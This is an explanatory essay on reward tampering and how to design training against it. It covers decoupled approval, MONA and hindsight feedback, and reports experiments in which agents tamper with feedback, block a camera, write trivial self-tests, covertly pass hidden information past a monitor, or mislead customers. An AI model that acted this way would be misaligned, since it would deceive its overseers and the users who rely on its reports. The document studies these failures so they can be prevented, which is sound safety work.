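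Many influences on a human evaluator favor some plans over others. Suppose the service persuades the manager that ten breakdowns a month is normal. A plan likely to lead to ten breakdowns may rise from a 2 to a 4, while a plan likely to lead to three stays at 5, the top of the scale. The better plan still leads, but by 1 point instead of 3. If the service instead persuades the manager that routine repairs do more harm than good, the manager rates plans that skip repairs higher and careful plans lower, which can reverse the order. A service that usually skips repairs would then benefit from the persuasion, even though the manager is rating a separate draft.

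### When the feedback arrives many steps later

Uesato and colleagues prove their results for feedback that arrives one step after the query. Extending the policy-gradient proof to a delay of d steps takes one change. Let C be the offset in the feedback by the time training uses it, and let b(k) be the average value of C when the agent has submitted query k in state s. The average update then contains the extra term

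Σ b(k) ∇π(k|s)

If b(k) has the same value b for every query, the term equals b × ∇1, which is zero as before. If b(k) varies, some corruption remains. With two actions, training favors tampering whenever b(tampering) − b(honest) exceeds the approval gap.

The offset depends on the state at step t + d, which depends on all the states in between. The proof therefore holds under a delay only if neither the offset nor the intervening states depend directly on the query. In a CFMDP, the second condition holds automatically for one step, because only the action determines the next state.

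Over six weeks, it is much harder to keep an unused draft from affecting its own rating. Suppose the manager reads the draft on day 1, likes its suggestion to raise the alarm thresholds, and tells the mechanics to do it. The log then records fewer alarms, and by day 35 the manager thinks very highly of the draft. Nobody officially carried out the draft, but it still changed the factory and its own rating. The service could also remember the draft and send the manager articles that support it throughout the month.

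Sealing the draft until day 35 would help with both problems. The developer stores it where neither the manager nor the running service can read it, so its contents can't affect the events of the month. Sealing doesn't prevent the draft from influencing its own rating once the manager opens it, since persuasive writing in the draft can favor it over the alternatives.

Delay also makes it easy to compute the gradient with the wrong policy. By day 42 the policy has usually changed, because other feedback has arrived. In the worked example, suppose the probability of tampering was 0.5 when the agent drew its action and query, and is 0.4 when the feedback arrives. If the developer computes the gradient with the current policy, the true approvals contribute −0.2 to the average update, but the offset no longer cancels and contributes +0.25. The total is +0.05, so training pushes the agent back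 toward tampering.

The cancellation works only when the gradient and the query come from the same policy. The developer can fix the error by storing the original gradient along with the query, or by multiplying the update by the query's current probability divided by its original probability.

### An untaken plan has no outcome

The developer made the manager wait so that the manager could see how the plan turned out. Under decoupled approval, the manager has to rate a different plan from the one the mechanics followed, but the month's breakdown log covers only the plan they followed. The bearings that the rated plan would have replaced are still in the machines. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval may be harder to give here, because the supervisor has to work out what would have happened. A frozen model could simulate the month under the rated plan, but its predictions can also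 be wrong.

Waiting still has some value because the manager can apply general lessons, such as the discovery about the packing line, to any draft. But decoupled approval can't directly reward a plan for an unexpectedly good result.

Training only on the months when the two drafts happen to match removes the protection against tampering. A designer might do this because the log then describes the plan that the manager rates. In the worked example, the remaining cases are the one where the honest action gets a feedback of 1 and the one where tampering gets a feedback of 5, which are the same figures as for ordinary approval.

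Using the log more loosely has a similar effect. Suppose the plan in force hides breakdowns by relabelling them. The log then shows fewer breakdowns, which makes plans of that type look effective but does little for plans that rely on repairs. If the service tends to write plans that relabel breakdowns, the falsified log raises ratings for the kind of plan it writes. Tampering with a measured outcome is therefore often self-aggrandizing, and decoupling protects against it less well than against a general rise in scores.

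### The REALab experiment

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval on REALab, the simulation in which the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback. The agent corrupts the feedback for the next step if it moves one of them, the offset block. If it moves the other, the base block, it corrupts all later feedback too, because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

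In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the true rewards and used it in place of a human evaluator. Its approval of an action was its estimate of that action's long-term value minus its average estimate over all actions, with no added penalty for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

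| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Non-embedded: true rewards, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

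The non-embedded agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate roughly shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. DA-PG matched that rate. The standard agent almost abandoned the task, and adding a penalty from a learned tampering detector didn't help.

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with myopic approval, before decoupling was added. This change cut tampering from 78% to 26% even in the Q-learning version, which shares its basic design with the standard agent. The approval agent had no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. It gathered apples until its route brought it close to a block, threw or carried the block for immediate gain, and then went back to the apples. Decoupling removed the advantage of this tampering.

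Decoupling had little effect on the policy-gradient agent's return. The averages were 13.4 and 13.7, and this difference could be due to chance because returns varied by up to about 1 between runs. Each figure in the table averages only two training runs, or three for the standard agent, although the evaluation covered 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agent, whose rates differed by 20 points.

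On another task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling did not reduce tampering compared with ordinary approval. Ordinary approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes, DA-PG in 1% and DA-QL in 3%, against 68% for the standard agent. Uesato and colleagues attribute the low rates to having trained this task's evaluator to disapprove of tampering. When an evaluator already recognises tampering, decoupling may not reduce it further.

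A simpler test used 1,000 random CFMDPs, each with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the corruptions were larger than the rewards. DA-PG earned more than 80% of the evaluator's own return in every CFMDP, while ordinary approval policy gradients did so in only 35% of them.

These results support the theory for the sort of corruption it covers, but they provide little evidence about a maintenance service with a six-week delay. Feedback in REALab arrives on the next step, and the simulated evaluator can accurately judge actions the agent didn't take. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the blocks allow only limited tampering. An agent can shift all its feedback permanently or change the feedback for the current step, but it can't permanently raise the feedback on particular actions. The simulation therefore leaves out a lasting form of self-aggrandizing corruption that a manager's changed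 opinions could easily produce.

The blocks also have nothing to do with collecting apples. In several experiments, Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far away. A service that talks to its evaluator as part of its job would come across opportunities to tamper much more often. Kumar and colleagues regard REALab as a unit test, so failing it is a serious warning, but passing it doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe elsewhere.

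### Evidence from language models

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of decoupled approval on language models. Farquhar and colleagues later used myopic training with approval in MONA, but MONA's overseer approves the action the agent takes.

The closest experiment on language models removes the model's control over its reward without a separate query. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer questions and grade their own answers. The self-assigned grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

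On a summarisation task, Llama's self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A version that gave no self-grades and trained on external scores reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed a large part of the inflation, but the models remained overconfident. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a direct reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

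The experiment's external score was secure by design, whereas decoupled approval is for cases in which the designer has no secure score. The experiment supports the general principle of separating an agent's output from its reward, but it doesn't test whether an independent query is enough.

A more recent study shows a weakness that decoupling wouldn't fix. Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a rater sees two of the model's responses and picks the better one. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a model to link quality with an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't.

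GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%. After training on these preferences, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

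The raters judged quality correctly, and nobody altered their scores. The habit spread because the model supplied the answers that the raters compared, and the answers with the habit tended to be better. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the habit about equally good, the habit no longer spread.

Under decoupled approval, the policy in training also generates the queries. If the maintenance service's clearest and most thorough drafts are also the ones that raise alarm thresholds, the manager's high ratings will reinforce both features, even if the mechanics never carry out any of the drafts the manager rates. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built such a link into their model, so their experiment doesn't measure how often these links arise on their own. A developer can look for them by asking the manager to rate pairs of drafts that differ only in the suspicious feature.

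## Rewarding each step at once for its expected consequences

Under decoupled approval, the manager rates a draft that nobody carries out. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, needs only one plan. The manager rates it on day 0, before the mechanics start, based on what they expect it to do over the coming month. The developer trains the service on that rating alone. The optimisation is myopic because later events don't affect the reward, even though the manager looks ahead when giving approval.

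MONA is a strict form of process-based supervision. The research organisation Ought uses this term for systems built from steps that people understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning in each step. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts everything at once to improve the final result. Ought compares process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Supervising the process helps with tasks whose outcomes take decades to arrive, and it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. But Ought expects developers to face strong pressure to return to outcome-based training, because they can nearly always improve a given metric by optimising the whole system for it.

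Scoring every step is not enough to prevent tampering, because developers often add the step scores to ordinary reinforcement learning, which still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns steps that look good and also set up a high final reward, even if that reward comes from tampering. MONA, by contrast, does not pass later rewards back.

### Tampering that needs more than one step

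Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two forms of reward hacking. In the single-step form, one undesired action gets a high reward. In the multi-step form, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward that depends on at least two of its steps, none of which would be enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could act on.

Suppose the service makes two decisions, and the manager scores each as soon as they see the result. On day 0, the service writes the plan, which may include a request for write access to the breakdown log. On day 28, it submits the month's log, and if it has write access, it can relabel breakdowns before submitting it. The scores here are invented.

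| What the service does | Score for the plan | Score for the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, honest log | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Request, honest log | 3.9 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Request, relabelled log | 3.9 | 5 | 8.9 |

Ordinary training without a discount favors the last row. Under MONA, only 4 and 3.9 matter on day 0, so training favors leaving the request out. The manager only has to see no benefit in the access and doesn't have to guess what the service wanted it for.

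The protection depends on that small difference. If the manager believes that write access would help with scheduling and gives the plan a 4.1, training teaches the service to ask for access. And if an administrator grants access for an unrelated reason, relabelling becomes a single-step hack that immediately scores 5 instead of 3.

### The objectives side by side

Let r(i) be the immediate reward at step i, T the last step and γ the discount factor. The overseer's approval(i) estimates how much the action at step i improves the prospects for the rest of the task. When the agent chooses its action at step i, training maximises one of the following:

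| Method | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | E[r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r(T)] |
| MONA | r(i) + approval(i) |
| M-step version | E[r(i) + γ r(i+1) + … + γ^(M−1) r(i+M−1) + approval(i+M−1)] |

In the factory, r(i) might be the cost of the parts the plan orders, which the manager knows on day 0, while approval(i) covers what the manager expects to happen afterwards. A single score can combine the two.

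A developer can use this method with an existing policy-gradient algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, added the approval to each reward and ran the usual update. This also makes credit assignment much easier, because a turn spent flattering the grader gets its own reward instead of sharing one final grade with sixty turns of honest work.

MONA provably finds an optimal policy if approval equals the exact value of continuing optimally after the action. If approval equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the MONA policy provably gets at least as much reward as the expert, because at every step it can pick a better action than the expert's. MONA could therefore outperform a policy that imitates the expert.

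Both proofs use the reward function r as written, including any mistakes in it. If r rewards a clean log however the service obtains it, asking for write access has a high "optimal" value, and approval based on that value would teach the service to ask. The approval therefore has to reflect what the manager wants from the factory.

### Which variables the agent can gain by controlling

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper applies the graphical test for instrumental control incentives. In its notation, sᵢ is the state that the action aᵢ immediately produces.

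| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| State sᵢ, immediate reward for step i | Incentive | Incentive |
| Approval for step i | Not part of the objective | Incentive |
| All later states and rewards | Incentive | No incentive |

The proof traces the arrows in the diagram. Under ordinary training, the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … leads to every later reward, and all of those rewards count. Under MONA, training at step i does not maximise the later rewards, and no arrow leads from them or from the later states to anything it does maximise. As before, "incentive" means only that an incentive is possible.

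The agent may still have an incentive to mislead the manager about its current action, but it has no incentive to use that action to raise the manager's approval next month.

The result also depends on how long a step lasts. If the developer attaches a day-35 rating to the plan as a one-step reward, the rating is not discounted, so the service can gain by influencing the log even with γ at 0. A reviewer should check both the discount factor and when the manager forms the judgement. Letting the approval depend on the log would create the same incentive (see the next section).

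### Looking M steps ahead

The third objective lies between the other two. Setting M = 1 gives MONA, and a larger M lets the agent plan over more steps. (The paper's formula includes one more reward, but the gridworld results use the count given here.) Unlike a discount, which gradually reduces the weight of distant rewards, this objective can count the next few rewards in full and ignore all later ones.

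Rewards beyond the cutoff can still influence today's action indirectly. With M = 2, the service chooses today's action partly for tomorrow's reward. That reward depends on what the service does tomorrow, and training shapes tomorrow's action using the following day's reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than optimising for the later rewards directly, but find the effect hard to predict.

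A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher total reward. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. A short-sighted agent can also complete the first half of a long reward hack by accident, because that half is rewarded, and then find the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that a horizon of M steps excludes every hack longer than M. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search.

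### Writing one's own tests

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, produces part of its own evaluation. It reads a programming problem and writes ten tests. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Gemini then writes the program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for length.

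Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reliable tests that the model never saw. They trained each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's reward also reinforced the tests that came before it.

Ordinary training reached a higher observed reward than MONA, but its programs passed fewer of the hidden tests. By about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input. Later the model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The models explored the trick under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

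The ordinarily trained model showed signs of hacking well before the training curves made it clear. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string. A reviewer could look for similar narrowing in a maintenance service, for example in the list of machines it proposes to monitor.

The setup is somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to be a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this affected exploration in subtle ways.

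### Deciding on loans

In the second experiment, Gemini summarises an invented loan application and then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. It should ignore the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. But Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

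A correct decision gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. Relying on cash flow therefore gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a much higher average suggests that information about nationality is getting through.

Over five seeds per method, MONA reached roughly 0.4 and ordinary training went well above that. The monitor penalized both very little, less than 0.002 on a scale of 1. To find out what the decisions depended on, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the same answer that counted as correct. The ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. Ordinary training had taught the model to convey nationality implicitly, by how favorably it described the same facts.

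One run suggests that the penalty was not what drove the model to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues had reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for discussing nationality openly, but it still conveyed the information covertly. They suspect that Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality, which limited what it tried during training. Removing a monitor from the reward would not necessarily make such a model more open.

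They also tested whether the trick took two steps by having an untrained copy of Gemini make the decision from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the slanted summary alone was enough. Later the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that its two steps had become coordinated. MONA prevented both versions of the trick because it never rewarded the summary for the decision that followed.

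### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, most closely resembles measurement tampering. An agent on a 4×4 grid pushes boxes into a hole, and the designer wants only one box in the hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, then put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice.

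Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer by calculating the long-run value of each situation for an agent that behaves as intended. They used this value as the approval, adding random noise to represent poor foresight, and then varied how many steps ahead the agent looked.

With a horizon of one step, the agent never learned to block the camera. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more of the possible starting positions. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without tampering. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, though it tampered less than with very noisy approval.

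In one variation of the experiment, training began from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit, so the method can work even after the agent has discovered the trick. In another variation, blocking the camera took more boxes and therefore more steps, and longer horizons were safe. A developer won't know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes in a factory, and so has to assume a low number.

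A fourth experiment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA, so ordinary training doesn't always produce a hack even when it would reward one.

### Approval from a learned model

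The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation that included the right answer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a replacement that a developer might have in practice. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict whether it would lead to tampering. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

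| Training | Tampered | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original team's released data contain, but they don't come from an independent training run. The third comes from Heath's own training, and its zero is weak evidence of safety because an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails to block cameras. Heath trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly used one seed per setting. Longer training might have recovered the intended behavior or brought the tampering back.

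The second classifier also needs examples of tampering. A developer who has them can already recognise the problem, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to. For a maintenance service, a more informative experiment would train only on the manager's forecasts and then test for kinds of tampering the manager had never considered.

### Choosing the size of a step

MONA reduces the problem of multi-step tampering to judging single steps, which is easier only if the steps are small enough. In the programming experiment, the model could still cheat within its second step by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also does not prevent the single-step hack of telling users what they want to hear.

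Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in one step. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is often a natural unit. For very capable systems, the safe size is unknown and might be extremely small.

Splitting a plan into smaller steps has drawbacks. A manager could miss a changed alarm threshold on page 31 of a forty-page maintenance plan, so the developer might have the service submit the plan in parts: the inspections, then the repairs, then any changes to monitoring. This makes the changed threshold easy to spot, but the manager has to judge the list of inspections before seeing the repairs, and so has to forecast more of the service's own behavior. The developer also has to train the service on a separate score for each part, because giving all the parts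 one overall grade would turn them back into a single large step.

Letting the service explain each part would help the manager see its purpose. It would also give the service more room for persuasion.

### Good moves that nobody can foresee

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer scoring each move as it was played would have given it a low score. MONA is designed to give up strategies like this, because a strategy that nobody understands might equally be exploiting a mistake in the reward. In Go the reward has no such mistakes, so giving up these strategies would only reduce performance.

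Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they judged that developers could still notice and fix most reward hacking. They advised closer monitoring first, except where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Late feedback on a running system can easily fall under this exception.

Critics think the loss goes well beyond the occasional brilliant move. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. To reward this email above a thousand others that sound just as sensible, the overseer has to know why the answer matters at this point in the project, and learning this might take almost as long as doing the work. Questions are especially hard to judge because an AI can claim to be unsure about a safety standard when it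 already knows the answer, and the overseer can't easily tell. Training then favors questions that look useful to the overseer over those that resolve the AI's real uncertainty.

How well an overseer can judge a step's expected consequences depends on the job. A plant manager who has run the same machines for years can judge a monthly plan fairly well, but would struggle to judge the forty-third command in a long software repair. AI assistants can help the overseer judge unfamiliar steps, but the approval is then only as reliable as their advice.

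### Does short-sighted training make a short-sighted agent?

MONA removes an incentive from training but does not guarantee what goals the trained model will have. A model may bring goals from earlier training, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training because a model might learn to optimise over longer periods anyway. To predict what a far-sighted manager will approve of, a model has to consider what will happen next month, and it could come to pursue those later outcomes for their own sake.

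There is a mathematical version of this doubt. For any approval function, one can write down an ordinary reward that produces the same best behavior:

reward now = approval now − γ × highest approval available at the next step

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards assigns each action a value equal to its approval, because the subtracted term cancels the value of continuing. On this view, MONA cannot be safer than ordinary training with a suitable reward.

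The equivalence fails when the agent can tamper with its scores, as in REALab, where only the ordinary agent had a reason to cross the room to the blocks. Agents seem able to learn tampering without already intending it. Cursor's coding model learned to issue invalid tool calls that kept its failures out of training, which required no elaborate plan because training failed to punish the habit. The opposing argument is that agents hardly ever find such opportunities by chance, so any agent that tampers must have already intended to. This is more plausible for tampering that is hard to carry out, such as breaking into a well-protected database.

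An overseer can also be manipulated by future outputs that they only imagine. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by imagining where the book is going. If they imagine the later chapters in enough detail, propaganda in those chapters can sway them before it is written. Imagining less detail reduces this danger but gives the AI poorer guidance. The trade-off looks favorable for a maintenance plan, since the manager can predict whether a bearing will hold without imagining every message the service might send.

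### What the manager has to judge on day 0

The manager has to forecast the condition of the machines, not the contents of the log or their own later opinion. If they forecast their own day-35 rating instead, they would reward successful tampering in advance, as the rating predictor described earlier would.

Suppose replacing a set of bearings would stop a machine for 8 hours. The manager believes that the old bearings have a 30% chance of failing within the month, and that a failure would stop the machine for 60 hours. Leaving them in place would then cause 0.3 × 60 = 18 hours of downtime on average, so replacing them would save 10. If the true chance is 20%, replacement still saves 4 hours on average, and the manager has rated the better plan higher despite the error. If the true chance is below about 13%, replacement causes more downtime than it prevents, and the manager has rated the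 worse plan higher. The forecasts behind a day-0 rating can therefore be imprecise, as long as they put the plans in the right order.

Besides the repairs, the manager should look for anything in the plan that would change how people later judge it:

- **Recording rules.** Does the plan alter an alarm threshold or the definition of a breakdown? If so, would the change still make sense if nobody ever rated the plan?
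- **Access.** Does the service ask for permissions that these repairs don't require?
- **Claims about what is normal.** If the plan states that ten stops a month is typical, do records from other factories agree?

The manager only has to withhold extra credit for a permission, without working out how the service might exploit it. A small deduction for any unexplained request is safer, because when scores are equal, training neither encourages nor discourages the request.

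The service's later messages and parts orders are separate steps, and each needs its own immediate score. No manager will rate hundreds of replies a month, so the developer could train a reward model on a sample of the manager's on-the-spot ratings and use it to score the rest, as long as its training data includes no day-35 ratings.

After the log closes on day 28, the manager can still use it to forecast better. If the bearings on three similar machines failed, the manager will rate the next plan differently. A falsified log would mislead the manager. After a month with raised thresholds and few recorded breakdowns, the manager may conclude that raising thresholds works and approve it next time. MONA gives the first plan no credit for misleading the manager, but it would reward the second plan for raising the thresholds again. Someone should therefore inspect the machines before the manager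 draws conclusions from the log.

The developer must also avoid using the log to decide which version of the service to keep. Otherwise those decisions would act as an outer loop that selects for the late outcomes the day-0 rating left out.

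## Deciding whether to judge before or after the consequences

A manager who rates the plan on day 0 can't be fooled by a falsified log, because there is no log yet. But the manager also doesn't know whether the bearings will hold, and much of what they believe about the bearings comes from the plan itself. Liang and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (Findings of ACL 2026) that this dependence is so harmful that evaluators should see the consequences before rating anything. But Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, argue that rating based on consequences brings back multi-step reward hacking, and both groups have experiments that support their position.

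### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues measure advice by what happens to the person who acts on it. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, such as the features a television really has, and let z be the person's state of mind at that moment. U(s, z) is the total reward the person can expect from then on. It depends on s because the features are fixed, and on z because the person's beliefs determine what they buy. There are two ways to estimate it:

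foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the person's own beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a world model

The AI's words shape the person's beliefs, so training on foresight value rewards the AI for raising expectations. The world model is a program that predicts what will happen. If it doesn't receive the conversation as input, the AI's words can't change what it predicts about the television. They can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the person does.

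Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution, and none of the televisions in the shop has it. A good purchase is worth 1, a bad one −1 and no purchase 0. A false sales pitch leaves the customer 90% sure that the cheapest set has it. The pitch's foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the honest answer's is 0. In hindsight the pitch is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0, so the honest answer now ranks higher.

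Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long the evaluator has to watch. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and the discount factor is γ, then N steps of hindsight give the difference in value between two AI policies to within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99 per day, total reward can't exceed 100. Watching for 35 days leaves an error of up to 70, and watching for 90 days leaves an error of up to 40. The maximum error shrinks towards zero as the watching period gets longer. But the proof assumes that the evaluator sees the true outcomes and judges them by fixed preferences. It accounts for what the evaluator learns by waiting longer, but not for the extra time the AI gets to change the records or the evaluator's mind.

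### The shop, the restaurant and the course adviser

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants. Each simulated shop offered three products, described by a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full list, while the customer had to ask. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome of the purchase.

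The customer compared conversations with two shops and chose the better service. With immediate feedback, they chose right after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", they first learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement. Liang and colleagues calculated each customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

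The results for Llama-2-7B appear below. PPO trains the assistant on new conversations scored by a learned reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the recorded comparisons.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
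| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight simulated by the larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but, on average, much worse off than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback raised initial satisfaction but lowered true utility, while simulated hindsight raised true utility.

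They also ran the shop with 200 people recruited online. In each of ten scenarios, ten people talked to an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten talked to one trained on hindsight. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
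|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The top row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on early ratings, because people gave the two assistants nearly the same score even though one regularly misled its customers.

Nobody in the study was spending their own money on a television, and the assistants' replies were written in advance. A bigger difference from the factory is that every fact the customers lacked already existed during the conversation. An auditor with the product list could have caught the false 8K claim immediately. The experiments therefore compare uninformed raters with informed ones, and waiting is only one way to inform a rater. The plant manager could have an engineer measure bearing wear on day 0. Waiting is necessary only for what no inspection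 can find, such as whether a worn bearing will fail this month.

### Hindsight without the wait

With simulated hindsight, a program generates a plausible outcome, the evaluator reads it and gives a rating, and training can continue the same day. The service has no five-week window in which to relabel stops or write to the manager, because the manager judges a simulated month.

The protection depends on keeping the simulator independent of the AI's output. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, and argue that the AI then has no incentive to distort the simulator, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. The row for the assistant's own model supports them, since a weaker simulator still produced positive utility. But training can still exploit a simulator's fixed errors. If the simulator always underestimates how often bearings fail, the service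 will learn to skip bearings without influencing the simulator.

Independence is also easier to arrange in a shop than in a factory, because talking about a television doesn't change its resolution. A maintenance plan is supposed to change the machines, so the simulator has to know what the plan contains. The developer could give the simulator only a bare table of the plan's machines, repairs and dates. A claim in the plan that ten stops a month is typical would then have no effect on the simulated month. The simulator should also report how many hours each machine was actually stopped, since raising the alarm thresholds would make even a simulated log look cleaner.

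Judging after the consequences also depends on what the evaluator sees. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and found that it did have adjustable racks, so they saw nothing wrong. True utility was about 0.81 instead of 1. The customer would have discovered the omission with what Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, which means learning everything about all the options. A plant manager on day 35 has only partial hindsight, because the log covers the plan that the mechanics followed and not the cheaper one the service never mentioned.

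A simulator that does well on old plans may do worse on new ones. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) uses a predictor of users' later feedback to choose between versions of a chatbot's written instructions. The predictor was right 75% of the time on recorded conversations, but the paper warns that its accuracy may shift once the chatbot's answers change. It recommends a final study with real people before deployment. Training similarly changes a maintenance service's plans, moving them towards whatever the simulator scores highly.

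### When outcomes bring reward hacking back

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes in their loan task, where Gemini summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. They had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the summary received no reward from Gemini's own later decision.

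Multi-step reward hacking returned anyway. Gemini quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions changed with the tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the loan decisions changed. This had not happened when the approval came from a language model that rated the summaries without seeing any decision.

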